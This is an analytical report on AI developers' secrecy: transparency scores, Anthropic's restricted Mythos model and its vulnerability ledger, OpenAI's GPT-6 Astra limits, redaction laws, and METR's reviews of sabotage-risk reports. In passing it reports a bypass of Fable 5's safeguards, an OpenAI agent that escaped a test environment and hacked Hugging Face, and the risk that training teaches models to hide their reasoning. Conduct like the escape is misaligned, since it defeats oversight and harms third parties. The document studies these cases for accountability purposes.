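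An end date also doesn't show whether a developer's motive is safety or commercial advantage, because commercial secrets lose value over time. Google DeepMind's reported embargo lasted six months, whereas many safety restrictions have no fixed length. The event the developer is waiting for matters more. Microsoft's researchers withheld details of their redesigned proteins until DNA companies had fixed their screening software. Nobody has identified a fix that takes six months for a typical paper on language models, but six months is long enough for a company to put a new method into a product before publishing it.

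The most useful evidence of why a company keeps secrets may be whether it withholds harmless facts that its competitors would like to know. A list of the publishers that sold a company its training text would help a rival negotiate with them but be of very little use to a terrorist. If the company hides the list, safety cannot explain all of its secrecy. The same is true if it suppresses an unflattering comparison with a rival, as Google DeepMind allegedly did. A company that publishes commercially valuable research but withholds one specific attack method is more believable when it cites safety.

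OpenAI's silence on GPT-4 partly fails this test. Both reasons apply to its training method, which could have helped a careless developer build a similar model. But the safety reason is weak for withholding the origins of its data. A third possible motive is legal, since developers have faced many lawsuits over copyrighted material and may not want to tell the plaintiffs what they used. For many of the withheld facts, outsiders won't be able to tell how much each motive mattered. A company could make this easier by giving a separate reason for each omission.

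### What the transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, measures how much AI companies disclose. It scores them on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025.

The rise was partly a result of the index itself, because in 2024 its researchers asked companies to submit reports, and many revealed information they had not published before. The 2025 scores are also not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because that edition changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some individual falls were too large to dismiss easily. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and that of the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

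Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. The first two are valuable to competitors, and details of computing power also reveal something about how to build a strong model. Information about a model's effects on its users would rarely help anyone cause a catastrophe, so fear of misuse is a poor explanation for withholding it. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. However, its models are less capable than the leading ones, so it has fewer dangerous details to reveal.

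The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a rather different picture. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

| Company | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | B- |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI | D |
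| DeepSeek, Mistral | D- |

These grades barely measure whether a company describes how it built its models. Only two of the ten indicators concern technical documents: the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a company gives its model, and the specification of how the model should behave. Anthropic was the only company that published both. The other indicators include reporting incidents to governments, supporting safety laws, answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence for now. A company could therefore improve its grade by agreeing with the institute more often, without revealing anything new about its models.

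OpenAI can thus earn one of the better grades for information sharing in one index and 35 out of 100 in the other. One would hope to see roughly this combination from a company that withheld technical details for safety reasons but was open about risks, though one would also expect it from a company that protected its trade secrets and published only what it lost little by sharing.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies report, and finds it hard to distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. For example, it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it. Withholding such information is sometimes sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences would also help someone trying to steal the weights.

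### Review boards and who pays for them

Most proposals for improving these decisions involve more people and a written procedure. Wasil and colleagues studied how biologists, nuclear scientists and computer security researchers handle dangerous information, and recommended three changes for AI laboratories. A Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with members from the safety and security teams, would consider sensitive releases. Staff would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing research or sharing a model. Laboratories would time-stamp the findings they kept secret and store them in a private repository.

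The time stamp addresses an old objection to secrecy, that a researcher who withholds a result may lose the credit to someone who publishes first. Gregory Breit's 1940 system for fission papers dealt with it in much the same way. A repository would also record what the laboratory knew and when, so a later reviewer could check whether it had kept the secret for too long.

Schuett and colleagues propose that an ethics board could write a company's rules on hazardous information, review individual papers and models, or commission an outside review. The board could be part of the company or a separate organisation under contract. It could also hear from whistleblowers whose evidence would be dangerous to make public. An employee who thinks the company is using safety as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result has few other ways to report it without risking a leak.

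The record of such boards is mixed. DeepMind's internal review committee played a key part in decisions about the release of AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes. But Google closed an external advisory council one week after announcing it in 2019, because of protests about some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. The resignations attracted attention, but the board had no power to stop the project.

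Binding powers would help, but reviewers who depend on the company for their income would still share some of its incentives. A member of the safety team who repeatedly blocks valuable papers, or insists on publishing embarrassing ones, may damage her career. Outside reviewers who hope for another contract can have the same problem. The AI Safety Index found that payments from developers limited the independence of external testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish. It also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

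Reviewers can be useful even if the company pays them. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and those audits are still worth having, partly because an auditor who signs false accounts can face legal penalties. For decisions about secrecy, the company could pay into a common fund whose managers chose the reviewers, or give the reviewers a long fixed term that it could not cut short. The reviewers would also need the right to say publicly that they disagreed with a decision, even if they could not reveal the withheld details. Otherwise the company could ignore them in private and still advertise that it had consulted them.

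## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted model and thousands of unpublished software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at attacking software. The model had found thousands of flaws in other people's software, and Anthropic kept nearly all the details secret because nobody had fixed those flaws yet. Anthropic restricted the model on its own judgement, but handled the flaws under a written policy with deadlines.

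### The leaked draft

The public first learned of the model from a leak. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. One was a draft announcement in which the company called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The software behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files public unless the user changed a setting. Anthropic blamed human error, closed off the files after Fortune alerted it, and confirmed that it was testing a new model.

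The leak created an attention hazard, since attackers could learn from it that AI would soon make their work easier, but not how to do anything. It didn't cause the restriction. In the draft, Anthropic already planned to start with organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own code, before it faced any public pressure. However, it wrote the draft for publication and knew that customers would read it.

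### A restriction that no policy required

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. In one test described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked models to write working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat. But Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to look overnight for a way to take over a computer remotely, and found a complete, working attack in the morning.

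Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, applies this policy to chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. In a footnote, the company said that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." The main reason was the model's skill at cyberattacks.

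Restricting the model was therefore a judgement call. Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a danger that its policy did not require it to address. However, a different chief executive could have put the same model on sale without breaking the policy, and there was no written test for when to end the restriction. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement, so the company had some time to consider the decision.

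### Who could use the model

About 50 partners received access at first, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic also let outside testers, including government organisations, examine the model before the announcement. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the programme later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

At first, partners also had to keep their findings confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that critics thought this left smaller organisations exposed, because a bank that found a flaw in widely used software could not warn others. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under the usual rules of responsible disclosure (Quartz, 2026). A spokeswoman said that the partners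 had asked for confidentiality, according to Tech Brew. That is plausible, since few companies want others to discuss the flaws in their products, but it means that the secrecy partly protected the partners' reputations.

In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of people had been using Mythos Preview without authorisation. Anthropic said it was investigating.

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report dated May 22, that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for the general release of such a model. Eighteen days later, on June 9, it released a newer and more capable model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

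On June 12, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained that officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, and Free Press Journal reported that some US organisations had also regained access to Mythos 5 with government approval.

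The public therefore waited about nine weeks for a model of this class. Anthropic may have had the new safeguards almost ready when it wrote its progress report, but it had not published a standard for them, so outsiders could not judge whether they were good enough. The Amazon report suggests that the caution in May was reasonable, though it doesn't show that anyone used the bypass to do harm.

### How a flaw reaches the people who can fix it

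Restricting the model could not protect anyone from the flaws it had already found, because another model or a human expert could find them too. Anthropic handles those flaws through coordinated disclosure. Its models search open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and list possible flaws. One of six external security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how severe it is and writes a report for the program's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request.

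Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on a dashboard.

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws on the models' list | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by external firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without this review | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
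| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, a high rate for automated work. But the figure includes real flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code. It also excludes the 63% of reports that Anthropic sent directly, which may contain more false alarms.

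The firms had confirmed over 4,000 more flaws than Anthropic had reported after the firms' review. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not had the capacity to report many flaws it knows are real, so the people who could patch them don't know about them.

Human review is the main bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends findings to projects that sign up for it, without human review. This is faster, but maintainers must then sort real flaws from false ones themselves. Several had told Anthropic in May that they were already short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

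### The deadlines and their exceptions

A maintainer who receives a report has limited time before Anthropic publishes the flaw. On November 16, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter limits for reports sent on or after January 1, 2027.

| Event | Reports sent before 2027 | Reports sent from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a critical or high-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
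| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publication if attackers are already exploiting the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Referral to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows many exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw. Anthropic may wait longer before publishing full details if a patch is unusually hard to install or very many people need it, and may publish sooner if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack. Anthropic can also change a deadline if a repair is exceptionally complex. It will agree on a timetable with the vendor for flaws in critical infrastructure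 or in technical standards that many programs share.

These exceptions are mostly sensible, since hospital equipment is harder to update than a phone. But they leave Anthropic free to decide how long almost any difficult flaw stays secret. The new deadline also depends on the flaw's severity, and Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about how severe it is, so a maintainer who calls a serious flaw "medium" would normally get an extra 15 days.

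The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) noted in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic had not said what deadline applies to those findings.

### Slow repairs and a fixed deadline

By November 2, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported, up from 6% in May, when the Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports. The true share is probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

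Many of the unpatched flaws had been reported months earlier. All 1,596 of those early reports were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws in this group, about 60% of the group would still have been unpatched. That share would be somewhat lower if the group contained many duplicates, which Anthropic later found among its reports. In May the company said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably left out flaws that were still unpatched.

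If a deadline arrives before the repair, the developer must either publish a flaw that attackers can still use or break its own rule. Anthropic has often chosen to wait. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, found that ten flaws had passed the 90-day limit without publication and that 168 more would reach it within 30 days (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still withholding critical and high-severity flaws past the deadline. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days, which will end in mid-December at the earliest.

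Waiting may have protected users, but a maintainer who has seen one deadline pass without consequences has less reason to hurry before the next. The shorter limits will make the choice harder, because at the repair rates implied by Lbath and colleagues' figures, maintainers would fix only 34% of OSS-Fuzz's reports and less than 10% of syzbot's within 30 days. A credible deadline can speed people up, but already overloaded volunteers probably can't work three times as fast.

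Anthropic justified the change by arguing that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The old 90-day limit depended on flaws staying private for months, which the company said they no longer reliably do. It reported that such rediscovery was becoming more common but did not publish the rate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) offers some support. Of the flaws that Anthropic had revealed by then, maintainers had patched 18 before receiving its report, presumably because they or someone else had found the same problem.

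In the break-even calculation, faster rediscovery favours publication only if publication also speeds up repairs, which it can't do if nobody is available to write a patch. Anthropic's promise to include a proposed patch with its reports where possible, and the free AI tools it offers maintainers, may therefore matter more than the number of days. Neither will help much with programs that nobody maintains any more.

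### Proving later what one knew earlier

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's findings while the details are secret. Carlini and colleagues admitted in April that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial solution, they included 15 hash commitments in their post, which are digital fingerprints of secret texts. These covered attacks on web browsers, a smartphone lock screen bypass and other findings. In May, Anthropic added a public ledger of commitments to its dashboard, and by November 2 it had 7,349 entries.

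For example, suppose a visitor discovers that a library's side gate doesn't lock properly, and wants to be able to prove later that she knew it today.

1. She writes down the finding: "The side gate opens if you lift the latch twice."
2. She adds some random text, such as "x7Kq2-mB90v-Tr4Lw".
3. She runs the whole text through SHA-3, a public standard for computing fingerprints of this kind. The version in Anthropic's ledger always produces 128 characters, however long the text. Suppose that hers begin with 5e81c0.
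4. She publishes the 128 characters and keeps the text secret. Nobody can work backwards from the characters to the text.
5. When the library has repaired the gate, she publishes the text, including the random part.
6. Anyone can now run the text through SHA-3 and compare the result with the characters she published earlier. If she had changed "twice" to "once", the two would look completely different.

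The random text is too long to guess, which stops a thief from finding the secret by trial and error. Without it, a thief who suspected that the secret concerned one of the library's gates could run a few thousand likely sentences through SHA-3 and see whether any result matched.

In the ledger, the secret text is a structured document. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists its contents: the name of the program, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate fingerprint of the attack code. The list doesn't include a random string. An outsider would still struggle to guess a full report word for word, along with its exact times and identifier, but adding a random string would also protect short reports and have no drawback.

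Anthropic reveals each ledger entry in stages. Before it reports the flaw to the maintainer, the entry shows only the hash and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It names the program only after the disclosure period ends, when readers can also download the full document and check it against the hash.

### What a matching hash leaves open

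A match shows that nobody altered the text after the hash was published, so Anthropic cannot quietly rewrite a vague suspicion as a precise discovery once somebody else has published the details. Publishing the hash also helps the company claim credit for a finding without revealing it.

The ledger's "date committed" is less reliable because it comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that it can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates in roughly its first three months. To know how long Anthropic has had a finding, outsiders should therefore rely on the earliest independently saved copy of the ledger that contains the hash. An outside time-stamping service could establish a reliable date for every entry.

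A hash also can't show that the text is true or important. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the files behind their commitments "could be empty". Readers can't check until Anthropic reveals the files, and it may never reveal some of them. Anthropic keeps every hash on the ledger, but if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the date. Such a finding may have been a false alarm, a known flaw or a report that Anthropic edited and listed again under a new hash. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones.

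The published hashes also can't be used to check whether the ledger is complete. Anthropic could leave out an embarrassing flaw, such as one in its own products, and the hashes would not reveal the omission. The headline totals need a separate check too. When Garrity compared the dashboard with the ledger in late summer, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger listed 202. Timing may explain part of the difference, but there were also mismatches between the lists of security advisories. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reported flaws, after finding many duplicates.

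Severity is a matter of judgement, so a hash cannot verify it. On the ledger, the external firms, which work under contract to Anthropic, gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases. Maintainers' ratings were much lower. Garrity found that, among the findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says this is because maintainers often apply rules specific to their project. Maintainers also know best how people use their software, though they may have some interest in playing down its flaws.

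A matching hash doesn't show that secrecy was justified. Someone could publish the hash of a harmless fact, hide the fact for a year and then reveal it, and the hash would still match. To judge whether the delay did any good, you would have to know whether attackers would otherwise have used the flaw and whether anyone was repairing it in the meantime.

### Caution or marketing

Many outsiders disliked having to take Anthropic's word. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He was also puzzled that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and considered Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

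There is some evidence for his suspicion. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive, and Anthropic wanted to attract customers. The files that leaked in March included plans for an invitation-only retreat at an English manor house, where chief executives of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. The early publicity also emphasised thousands of critical and high-severity flaws, many of which maintainers would probably have rated lower. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, accepted one of them, while three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

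The restriction limited independent testing but did not prevent it. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. XBOW, a security company, judged it a significant step up over all existing models on its own test of attacks on websites. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla's result is hard to dismiss as publicity, because companies do not usually change their code to make a supplier look good. Still, Anthropic decided who could test the model, so sceptics it had not approved could not repeat the tests.

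Schneier and Anthropic may also have been discussing different abilities. Anthropic says that publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, and it used Opus 4.6 to find serious ones almost everywhere it looked. It justified the restriction more by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks, and its Firefox test showed a very large gap between models in that ability. Someone who compared only how many flaws each model found could reasonably have thought the danger was exaggerated.

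Later events mostly support the claim that the model was powerful. By November the public could read dozens of advisories for flaws that Anthropic's models had found in important programs such as the Linux kernel and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Mythos Preview also later found the attack on HAWK. The low patch rate is less suspicious than it seemed in May. Anthropic can no longer say, as it could then, that most reports are recent, but overloaded maintainers are still enough to explain the rate. Anthropic may still have had a marketing motive, since a company can benefit from a true warning.

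### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

Five months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-6 Astra and restricted some of the model's abilities instead of the whole model. Under OpenAI's written rules, the Preparedness Framework, GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

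OpenAI first slowed the release to add safety tests. Fortune (2026) reported that a pause after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had also delayed it by some weeks. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak access programme on September 3, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it within days.

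Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the general version could do defensive work, such as checking code for security problems, but blocked requests to create attacks. Only a small group of "alpha testers" could use the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to give more defenders advanced access through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* described a dedicated security model that the company introduced in November for trusted defenders in the Daybreak programme.

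This closely resembles what Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Ordinary users get most of the benefit of a new model, and the company can sell it, but the public version still contains the dangerous abilities. Protection depends on safeguards that many people will try to get round, and Amazon's researchers had shown with Fable 5 that they can succeed within days. Mythos Preview avoided that risk by having far fewer users, though they had access to much more of the model's abilities.

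The delay between the two companies also gives a rough idea of how long such a restriction stays useful. In May, Mythos Preview had the best results on ExploitBench, a test of how well models develop attacks. Android Central reported that Astra scored 100% on it in September. Anthropic had warned from the start that other companies would soon have similar models, and defenders seem to have had about five months to prepare.

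OpenAI's written threshold is better than a pure judgement call because outsiders can at least ask whether the company followed its own rule. But OpenAI itself measures whether a model has reached the threshold. It was also more secretive than Anthropic about who received the restricted version. It told Fortune that the alpha testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore didn't know whom to ask about the unrestricted Astra, whereas they could ask Mozilla what Mythos Preview had found in Firefox.

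## Redacted safety reports: what the law allows and who checks the cuts

OpenAI wrote the safety document that explained to the public why it had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of AI models comes from documents like this. Before publishing one, a developer can redact, or remove, details that would help an attacker. But those details might also help a competitor or embarrass the company, and readers can't check the reason for a cut because they can't see what was removed.

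Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have set rules for what developers may remove from safety reports. Separately, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed unredacted reports since 2025 and published its assessments.

### What developers must publish

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but its heaviest requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

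A company of that size must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. For models it uses internally, it sends a summary of the risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

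A developer may redact the published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. It must also keep the full text for five years. For example, it might replace a paragraph with a note saying that the missing text described how it filters training data and that competitors could copy the method.

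New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains almost exactly the same redaction rule.

The European Union relies more on a regulator. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign give the Commission's AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it, and a full report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They may redact the model report only if national security law requires it. The public gets only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may leave out of these summaries any details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the clause on public summaries does not require them to mark or explain what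 they left out.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| Grounds for removing text from public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
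| Must the company explain the removal? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No |
| How long it must keep the details | Five years | Five years | At least ten years for technical documentation |
| Who automatically receives the full text | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting the gravest incidents to the government | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

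SB 53 does not expressly entitle anyone to demand the unredacted text. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it publishes a document that breaks the rules, and could presumably obtain the full text during an investigation or lawsuit. But he would first need a reason to suspect the redaction, and he may have little evidence beyond the company's own explanation.

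*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules, which California's law did not give its own agency. The office could use that power to ask for unredacted copies of safety reports.

### Leaving things out without redacting them

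The state rules cover passages that a company removes from a document, but they are much less effective when the company never writes the passage. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a company can leave an awkward result out of a summary without marking a gap or giving a reason. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a bad enough omission might break that rule. However, it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an outsider would have trouble proving that a result was missing.

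SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the company makes the model available to others. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and the law did not require a public report during that time.

An independent auditor could check both what a company redacts and what it omits. New York's original act required large developers to hire one every year and publish a redacted version of the findings. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments dropped this requirement to match California's law, SB 53, which doesn't require audits. Under SB 53, a company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill a senator introduced in May 2026, would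 bring back some form of outside verification.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safety measures its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed about what the framework required. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, understood the company to be saying that the criteria were ambiguous, and wrote that they did not seem ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

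The Midas Project could make this accusation because OpenAI had published its criteria. If the company had redacted them as a trade secret, outsiders would have had nothing to compare its conduct with. Regulators should therefore be more sceptical when a company redacts the rules it sets for itself than when it redacts its technical results.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, one of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the lawsuit on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after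 the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public and calls it a "public nuisance", a claim that does not depend on SB 53. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

The case concerns OpenAI's safeguards and its promises about them. No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether an AI company's redaction was justified, so it is unclear how strictly judges would read "necessary". New York's rule has not yet taken effect. The EU Code is voluntary, so the Commission would have to enforce the AI Act rather than the Code.

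### What METR saw in 2025

Anthropic let outsiders check its redactions before either state's law took effect. In August 2025 it gave a small team at METR a draft report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, describes the process in unusual detail.

METR received both the full draft and the version meant for the public, so it could compare them line by line. It also received an unredacted review by Anthropic's internal critics, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic answered in writing and on calls.

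Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on four aspects of the redactions:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave the public;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- whether any of the missing text was relevant to METR's disagreements with the report.

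The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each place where it had removed text. METR confirmed this, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the report was intact.

Anthropic said it had removed the passages to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that everything missing fell into these categories and called the redactions "justified on balance". But in explaining its verdict, METR weighed transparency against Anthropic's competitive interest and wrote that the missing details would plausibly benefit competitors. It did not say how many of those details would also have helped someone misuse a model. The review is therefore better evidence that Anthropic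 was protecting real trade secrets than that publishing them would have been dangerous. As with OpenAI's silence on GPT-4, the two motives are hard to separate, even for a reviewer who has read the missing text.

METR also persuaded Anthropic to reveal a little more. The draft's public version did not explain how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic difference in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, or between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR considered the explanation important and recommended including a summary. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and added some details about Opus 4.1. METR agreed that the estimate itself could stay secret, and said that these were the only redactions relevant to its assessment.

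That helps a sceptical reader see which missing facts the conclusion depends on. But METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate, so the reader still has to trust it.

### Checking the facts behind the text

Comparing two versions of a report can't reveal a mistake that appears in both. METR therefore sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked it to confirm each one. One assumption was that Anthropic knew of no relevant ability it had not disclosed to METR. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

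METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR did not suggest that Anthropic had tried to mislead it. The company hadn't known about the possible problem and might not have found it if METR hadn't asked.

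METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not substantially contradict the company's. One interview is a very weak test, especially when the person may have volunteered.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication because the two had signed a non-disclosure agreement. METR understood informally that the review was only to prevent leaks of confidential information, and reported that Anthropic changed nothing. The public has seen the questions in the list of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers.

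### Harsher reviews in 2026

In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published one review of the February 11 version and another of the version it received on March 3, which was newer than the public report. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version in content, though perhaps not in wording, and promised a further review if any differences affected its opinions.

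METR was sensible to publish both reviews. If it had published only the second, it would have been vouching for a text the public could not yet read, and Anthropic would have got credit for corrections it had not yet published.

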